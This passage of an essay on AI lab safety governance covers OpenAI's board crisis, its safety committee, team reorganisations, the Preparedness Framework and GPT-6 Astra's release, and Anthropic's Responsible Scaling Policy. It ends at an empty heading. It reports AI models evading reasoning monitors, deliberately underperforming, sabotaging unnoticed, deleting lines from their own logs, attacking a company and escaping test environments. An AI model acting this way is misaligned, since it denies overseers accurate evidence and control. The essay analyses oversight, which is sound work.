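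The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. Without her, he argued, Altman would have had a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint sympathetic directors and make the majority permanent. Altman would have had that majority if the three insiders voted together, since only two outsiders would have remained. But Sutskever, one of the insiders, was by then preparing to vote against him. Gwern also had no evidence of Altman's intentions and inferred them from his incentives. Even so, the directors had reason to worry, because a chief executive who can choose the directors is no longer really accountable to them.

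Toner said the directors were sure that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plan, which helps explain their secrecy. She has also called it "totally false" that a research breakthrough known as Q* influenced the decision, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. Neither her account nor Sutskever's depends on the discovery of a dangerous model.

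### Overpowered, or at fault

Many people who worry about AI risk concluded that the board had used the authority it was designed to have, and that people with money at stake had made that authority useless. Critics of the board thought it had acted recklessly, because it gave Altman no chance to answer the allegations, surprised its most important partner, and then went through two interim chief executives in three days.

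The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion and believed the dismissal would reduce internal management problems. It also found that they had acted on a short timetable, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

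The last finding vindicates Altman less than it might seem to, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it doesn't have to. OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders can't see how the investigators dealt with the disputed approvals. The directors who received the report also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back.

The finding about safety is compatible with Toner's account. She complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including whether features had been through a safety review. She did not claim that a particular product was about to cause harm. But when directors cannot trust what the chief executive tells them, they are less able to oversee every later model, even if the current one is not dangerous.

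Both readings of the episode seem partly right. Secrecy before the vote served a purpose if the directors were right about how Altman would react. It served much less purpose by Friday afternoon, when he already knew and 770 employees were waiting for an explanation. Nobody knows whether specific examples would have divided the staff. Employees would still have had their equity and Microsoft's offer to consider, but they would have had some evidence to weigh against them.

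### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after it dissolved a team that worked on controlling future, more capable models. Initially the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman sat on the committee with three other directors, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees were also members, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The chief executive was therefore helping to oversee decisions he was responsible for, alongside people who worked for him.

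In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Altman left the committee, and a company spokesperson later declined to comment to Obsolete on his departure. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder reported that the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Kolter understood the technology, and none of the four reported to Altman. But the committee was still part of a board that staff and investors had forced to back down a year earlier.

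### What the attorneys general secured in 2025

OpenAI next tried to change its structure. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without a cap on profits. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, more than 30 experts, including nine former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. The company replied that its nonprofit would become stronger and that any changes would benefit the public, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025).

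The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because California supervises charitable assets in the state and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. In October 2025, both accepted a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the corporation and can still appoint and remove its directors.

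The main provisions on safety are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security.
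- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.
- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

In the invented launch, the model that deleted lines from its own log had crossed no threshold, but a committee with the third provision's power could have stopped the launch anyway. It would still have had to learn about the deletions, and they were not in the summary that reached the board committee. The chair's right to information has the same limit, because it covers what the corporation's directors receive, and they depend on management for information too.

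In 2023, the board could only dismiss Altman or keep him. The nonprofit now has a milder sanction, because the committee can delay a model without dismissing anyone, which gives staff and investors much less reason to revolt. The agreement also requires senior managers to be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the nonprofit to give notice before any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes over the agreement go to a San Francisco court.

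Critics doubted that this was enough. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the April letter, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

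### Two formal delays

Soon after the agreement, Kolter declined to tell an interviewer whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release because its proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Six months later, in May 2026, he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

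This is the clearest public evidence that the committee affects releases, and it answers part of Weissman's objection. But Kolter's testimony does not establish which models were late, for how long, or what worried the committee. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. The 2023 board's authority also looked secure until the board did something that employees and investors strongly opposed.

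In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI had complied with the provision on halting releases, but it questioned the committee's independence and resources. Staff of Encode and another advocacy group wrote the review, so it is not neutral, although much of its case is about what OpenAI has not disclosed. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, nor is OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security". The review found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company. By contrast, about 200 people work on safety inside OpenAI, according to Kolter's testimony.

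Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the corporation, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have been describing only its staff. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit holds the power to stop a release.

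The two boards also had almost the same members. When the review appeared, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The others have duties to both organizations, and the restructuring gave the nonprofit itself a financial stake worth close to $200 billion. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but they would still know how much money a delay would cost.

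OpenAI has since added a second such director. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the company from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. The day after joining, Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

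His appointment appears to meet the condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which requires two nonprofit-only directors, including the committee's chair, within a year. California's slightly different wording refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which, read literally, means someone already on the board in October 2025.

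Later that month, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee, which may have asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it. The decision can't be counted as a third use of the committee's power until OpenAI discloses what role the committee played.

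In a radio interview on September 29, transcribed in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner said she thought the delay was a good decision. Asked how seriously OpenAI had taken safety until then, she said the question applied to the whole industry, because every company says it wants to build AI the right way but faces pressure from competitors. She added that there was no settled science of how to develop such systems safely, so the companies were improvising.

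## OpenAI's safety teams and whom they report to

The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are part-time and rely on evidence gathered by the company's staff, whom OpenAI has often reorganised. Since 2023, OpenAI has had at least five teams with some role in safety. It has closed three and disputes a newspaper report that it closed a fourth.

| Team | Dates | Leaders | Task | Reporting line | Fate |
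|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Find ways to control AI much more intelligent than people | Sutskever was chief scientist and worked under Sam Altman | Closed after both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Unclear | Closed when Brundage left |
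| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Promote the company's mission among staff and the public | Altman, at the start | Closed; Achiam became chief futurist and later left |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Aleksander Madry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro from early 2026 | Measure whether models could cause catastrophes | By August 2026, leaders for separate subjects reported to Saachi Jain | Disputed |
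| Safety Systems | From 2023 | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | Make models safe before and after release | Since July 2026, Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Active |

Some of these closures were more serious than others. Mission Alignment did not test models, so closing it removed no check on a launch. AGI Readiness gave advice, and Brundage wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. Superalignment did technical research, and OpenAI had publicly promised it a share of the company's computing power.

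### The promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It also said this work would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. Research on large models needs many specialised chips, and a team without them can do little beyond theory and small experiments.

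OpenAI's promise to give the team 20 percent of the computing it had in 2023, over four years, could be read in two ways. If OpenAI had 1,000 chips at the time, the promise could have meant the use of 200 chips for all four years, or the equivalent of 200 chips for one year, which is 50 chips at a time when spread over four. Under either reading, the team's share would shrink as the company grew, because the promise was based on what OpenAI had in 2023. Once OpenAI had 5,000 chips, 200 would be 4 percent of the total and 50 would be 1 percent.

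In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received close to the 20 percent of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI has not published how much computing power the team received, so outsiders can't check the claim, but it fits what Leike wrote under his own name.

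Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). On May 17, Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities. He said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

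Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer statement. They defended the company's record, said there was no proven playbook for developing AGI safely, and accepted that meeting their safety standards might delay releases. They did not address the 20 percent.

The Superalignment team had a leader who was in senior management and, until November 2023, on the board. Neither that leader's position nor OpenAI's public promise gave the team control of the chips. In Grote and colleagues' terms, the team was accountable for a very hard problem without controlling the means to solve it.

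Research leaders still seem to control computing power. In a podcast interview in September 2026, Brockman called allocating it the hardest problem at OpenAI, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). He said that "Mark" or "Jakob" made the actual decisions about research computing, presumably meaning Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. If so, a safety team that wants more computing power must persuade executives who also need it to build the next model.

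### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference and the same week that Leike and Sutskever resigned. In September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that safety staff had nine days to test the model. Its sources said the staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. The first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to release. The sources said a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs.

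*The Washington Post* had reported in July that OpenAI squeezed the Preparedness tests into one week and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A company spokesperson said that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that OpenAI had not cut corners on safety. In August 2024, OpenAI published a "medium" rating for the model's persuasion risk, a level at which its framework then allowed release. The published rating conflicts with the anonymous account of the later analysis, but it doesn't show whether the tests were rushed.

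Whoever set the launch date effectively decided how much evidence there would be. A committee reviewing the results could have spotted a failed test, but not a fault that staff had no time to look for. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so a disputed persuasion result would no longer enter the framework's decision process.

### The decision path in the Preparedness Framework

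The current version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised rewrite by the end of November 2026. Under the current version, a release decision goes through seven steps.

1. **Scope.** The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, major new agents even if only staff will use them, and significant changes to existing models. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.
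2. **Testing.** Staff run automated tests on the model at its most capable settings, with a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. OpenAI has decided beforehand which scores suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
3. **Rating.** The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.
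4. **Safeguards.** For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and how much risk remains.
5. **Recommendation.** The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.
6. **Decision.** The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk.
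7. **Review.** The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The framework specifies who makes the final decision but is vague about who does the assessment. OpenAI said in 2023 that a new dedicated team, Preparedness, would drive this work, including the research and monitoring, but the 2025 text does not assign the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report to any team. OpenAI could therefore close Preparedness without breaking the framework, as long as someone wrote the reports.

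The Safety Advisory Group is also less independent than its place in the sequence suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who has the final say within the group. OpenAI says the leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". This stops the group from holding up a launch by failing to reach a conclusion, but it also lets the chief executive act before hearing advice he might not like.

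In 2025, OpenAI brought all its safety governance under the group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired at the time. She left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is unclear whether she was still the chair when she left, or who chairs the group now.

The framework does not prevent the chief executive from designating the head of research to make the final decision. That person would then accept the remaining risk of a model that their own staff had built. The strongest check on such a decision is the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases, which comes from the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, not the framework.

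The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but the same leadership that wants to compete would decide whether OpenAI had met them.

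OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, but the two overlap and may define catastrophic risk differently, so an employee with a worrying result may have to consult both.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams under one leader, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Safety staff would now report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, adds that Glaese reports to Mark Chen. The newsletter is not an established source, but the claim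 is plausible because Chen announced the change.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and taken over from Lilian Weng in 2024. His work had included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. His departure followed the reorganisation, but it is unclear whether the reorganisation caused it. Stan also notes that the reorganisation was the second in under two years to put OpenAI's safety organisation under a research leader.

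In his memo to staff, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and that this had made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He reasoned that the safety organisation should adapt to the faster pace, but he could also have concluded that OpenAI was releasing models too fast for its safety staff.

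A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and moved its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

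In an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), The Next Web noted that nobody disputed the division of work by subject. The two accounts still disagree about whether several subject leaders with the same manager make up a team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of the update. The Next Web also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article.

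That question matters because dangerous capabilities can combine, as when a model uses its skill at cyberattacks to escape the monitoring that limits its other risks. Constantin originally argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain has one, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company still had a Head of Preparedness. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by saying whether that person still has staff and a budget, and who now writes the Capabilities Reports.

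Several other people with safety or ethics roles left around this time. Axios listed Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. According to Asianet Newsable's *Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window Into Automated Attacks*, Brockman said he did not consider the departures "atypical" and that OpenAI's were simply scrutinised more than other companies'. He may be right about the number, but interviews with ethics staff at other companies suggest that companies can lose knowledge of unresolved problems when the people who hold it leave. The departures at OpenAI also came while its reporting lines were changing.

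### The case for integration

Chen argues for placing safety within research so that the safety team knows about a model early enough to work with researchers during training and change what the model learns. A team that first sees a finished model can only accept it, add filters or object to the launch. The interviews with responsible AI staff at other companies support this point about timing.

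Integration also gives safety staff better information. It is harder to withhold information from a safety researcher who attends training meetings and can read test transcripts than from the bank risk staff in Schuett's sources. The researcher can also ask an engineer about a strange result without filing a request.

Some of the most important safeguards are also part of training. Staff can't teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or to stay within its instructions, without access to the training process. A separate department would have to ask the research organisation to do this work, and Superalignment's difficulty getting computing power suggests that such requests might not be met.

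### The case for independence

The argument for independence is that reviewers should not report to the person whose work they review. Glaese is now responsible for research and for the staff who judge whether its models are safe. If Jain's staff find a problem that delays a model, they may also delay their own vice president's research. Glaese may handle this conflict conscientiously, but Jain's staff know who influences their promotions and resources, and may soften their objections without being asked.

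The EU Code of Practice addresses the same concern. It describes a separate executive responsible for monitoring, a role Glaese could not fill because she holds a research post. OpenAI could appoint someone else or choose not to rely on the Code's presumption of compliance, so its new reporting line does not by itself breach the Code.

Independence also has disadvantages. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 was legally independent of him but knew too little about what was happening in the company. With an independent safety department, researchers could end up submitting models only when they were finished, then arguing about the delay. The department would also need its own computing power and access to test results, and duplicating these is expensive.

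The two arguments are strongest for different jobs. People who build safeguards need to work closely with the people who train the model, while those who decide whether the safeguards are good enough need some distance from both groups. At OpenAI, according to the spokesperson, the leaders of the dangerous-capability work are under Jain, whose organisation also builds safeguards. Chen's "more direct role" in launch decisions therefore gives more influence to staff who may have helped build the safeguards they are judging.

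The Safety Advisory Group could provide the missing independence if most of its members worked outside research and the leadership could not replace them every year. Under the current rules, the first reviewers who clearly don't work for the chief executive are the directors on the Safety and Security Committee. By the time they consider a question, the research and safety organisations have usually agreed on what the evidence shows.

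### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The release of GPT-6 Astra was an early but imperfect test of the new structure. Much of the model's development must have taken place before the July reorganisation. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month, which would have made almost any management more cautious.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had told the US government. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, which none of its models had received before.

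OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that staff built a new test of hacking skill because Astra might have seen the problems in a standard one during training. The new test used 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. The assessment was thorough, combining automated tests with the kind of deep dive that the framework allows.

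It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the framework once it suspected a Critical rating. The current framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. The Critical rating came four days later, and no updated framework had appeared by then.

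OpenAI may have written a standard for Critical-level safeguards internally before restarting the run. In its September post, the company says the safeguards had to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and concludes that they reduced the risk enough for release. But the published framework gives example safeguards only for the High level, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set a standard and then met it, or decided what was adequate while preparing the release.

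OpenAI's safety work on Astra gives some support to Chen's case for integration. It changed the training data, the way researchers graded the model during training, and the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the models into giving cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In another test, staff gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. A filter added just before launch would probably not have had this effect.

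These improvements may have begun before the reorganisation, however, and the tests came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means that about 1 in 12 test requests got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI relied on further safeguards to stop these, including software that screens requests. It also gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend a similar step, releasing a model under narrower conditions. OpenAI did not mention the group in either of its September posts on Astra, so the group's recommendation is unknown.

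OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, gives the strongest reason to want an independent reviewer. One of Astra's safeguards was software that read its written reasoning and stopped the model if it seemed about to do something unauthorised. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

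OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than Sol to break security rules. That argument is reasonable, but it partly relies on Astra's good behaviour in tests to excuse a weakness in the monitoring. Under the new reporting lines, the people who improved Astra's behaviour and the people who judged the weakened monitor probably answered to the same vice president. Publishing the unfavourable result counts in the company's favour, since a safety team fully under management's control would have been unlikely to get it into a launch announcement.

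OpenAI's new monitoring also added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team the same percentage, but the two figures are not comparable. The promise was a share of the company's computing power for open-ended research, whereas the monitoring overhead is extra computing needed to run particular models. Safety teams may get chips more easily when a release depends on their work than when its benefits are years away.

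### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which tended to exceed what users had authorised. This was an expensive decision for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Jain explained it publicly, which fits Chen's promise of a more direct role in launch decisions.

The decision also concerned a tendency, and the framework covers tendencies mainly in models that have crossed a capability threshold. Astra had already reached Critical, so its successor's behaviour clearly fell under the formal process, unlike the log deletions in the invented case.

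But the circumstances make it hard to attribute the delay to the reporting line. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days in late September after another escape from a test environment. With regulators and journalists watching, a safety department might have recommended delay whether it was independent or inside research, and the executives might have agreed in either case.

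In November, OpenAI described changes that could outlast the current alarm. It now asks for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. It also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and has acknowledged that this slows releases. Before Astra's release, it introduced an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. Such a test is more useful than a general promise of early influence because staff can point to a failed result instead of having to persuade their manager. Its value still depends on who sets the pass mark and who can waive it.

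No publicly known case yet shows how this structure works when research leaders want to release a model, safety staff object, and no recent incident has made caution the easier choice. The framework requires OpenAI to document the reports it sends to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. If the two Astra models went through that process, the company should already have a record of who recommended what. Publishing even a summary would let outsiders see whether safety staff changed either decision or agreed with what executives had already decided.

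## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the policy behind the role

OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone he designates. Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision with a named employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The title comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes it as the first framework of its kind and reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic had revised it eight times by July 2026.

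### What the officer does

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him, as Anthropic announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Both men combined the role with another senior job.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. Under it, the officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, and handles reports of violations.

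The three lines model would split these duties among several people. Stelling and colleagues found the officer's place in that model unclear, but the wording suggests a decision-maker, because the officer and the chief executive make "the ultimate determination" about a model's risks. In Grote and colleagues' terms, this is a strength because the person who answers for the policy can also refuse a release. But it means no executive has the main job of finding fault with the decision, and a refusal might delay a chief science officer's own research.

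Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, let the officer order a full assessment of any model and limit further training of a model just below a danger threshold. Version 3.4 includes neither of these specific powers. The officer's general duty to approve development decisions may cover both, but an officer who wants to stop a training run is in a stronger position when a written rule names that power.

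### One release decision, step by step

If Anthropic wanted to release the hypothetical coding model that deleted lines from its own log, its experts would assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. These reports cover how models behave as well as what they can do, so the report could include the deletions even though they crossed no capability threshold. The deletions would probably come under "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", a category for models that could sabotage a developer's research or tamper with evidence about their own safety.

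The experts would then ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) assigned this to "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from a colleague at the next desk, as the false reassurance did in the invented company.

The chief executive and the officer would receive the report and the feedback, and decide whether the assessment was adequate and whether the release could go ahead. The wording suggests that both must approve, but the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

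Once they approve the report, they must "promptly" send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. Version 2.2 required them to do this before deployment. Without that requirement, directors may first learn of a problem after deployment, when they would have to ask for a recall instead of a delay.

The report needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models already cause most of it. The policy does not specify who judges whether the case relies heavily on this argument, so presumably the two people who want approval judge this first.

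The hypothetical coding model might also be released between reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A model released just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the coding model might be only a modest improvement. The officer might still have to approve the launch, but the board and the Trust might not read about the deletions until long after customers had the model.

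### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

In 2023, Anthropic described the Trust as a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed this power to grow until the Trust could elect a majority. The trustees can therefore influence the body that can dismiss the chief executive.

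A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this provision by saying the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. Critics objected that a body meant to stand up to investors isn't fully independent if investors can vote its powers away. Both points are reasonable, and how much the provision weakens the Trust depends on how large the supermajority must be and who owns the shares.

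The Trust gained some direct influence over safety in April 2026, through version 3.2 of the policy. It can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. This gives the trustees a way to check what managers tell them, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

The Trust has less say over the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees can object to a weaker rule, but can block it only through the directors they have elected.

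### How staff report noncompliance

Anthropic's employees have three main ways to raise safety concerns, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. They can use an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes in an undated summary that the anonymous channel covers only that policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate rules.

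When Anthropic announced the channel in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, readers asked it to publish the rules or let an outside auditor judge them. Anthropic has since published the rules. In an update released to staff in February 2026 and to the public in March, it expanded the channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Someone like the invented evaluator, who had a worrying result but no obvious breach to report, could use that option.

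Reports used to go to the officer by default. Under the 2026 versions, staff can choose between recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must investigate each report, document its findings, and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

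The policy requires that a complaint about the officer's conduct be able to reach at least one board member. AIWI's summary, which names Kaplan as the officer, lists Anthropic's president as the recipient. The president, Daniela Amodei, has also been a director, so this arrangement can satisfy the rule. But she is also a senior manager and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so an employee might not consider her independent. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, although he and the officer decide on risks together.

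### Four lapses that Anthropic found itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four occasions when it had not fully complied:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of how well a model works alone, although the policy could be read as requiring a policy update first.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts.
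- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required for further scaling.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. The third looks the most serious, because a dangerous model can seem safe if testers don't get its best performance. Anthropic thought it probably hadn't substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

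Anthropic dealt with the other three by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous wording on placeholder tests, and acknowledged that nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Each change had a good reason. Anthropic had found, for example, that a three-month deadline led to rushed tests. But the company wrote the rules, found the breaches, judged them harmless and then revised the rules, so outsiders had no independent finding to compare with its own.

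Anthropic's yearly outside review, which covers only procedure, would easily catch a missed deadline but might not catch a weak test.

### What version 3.0 changed

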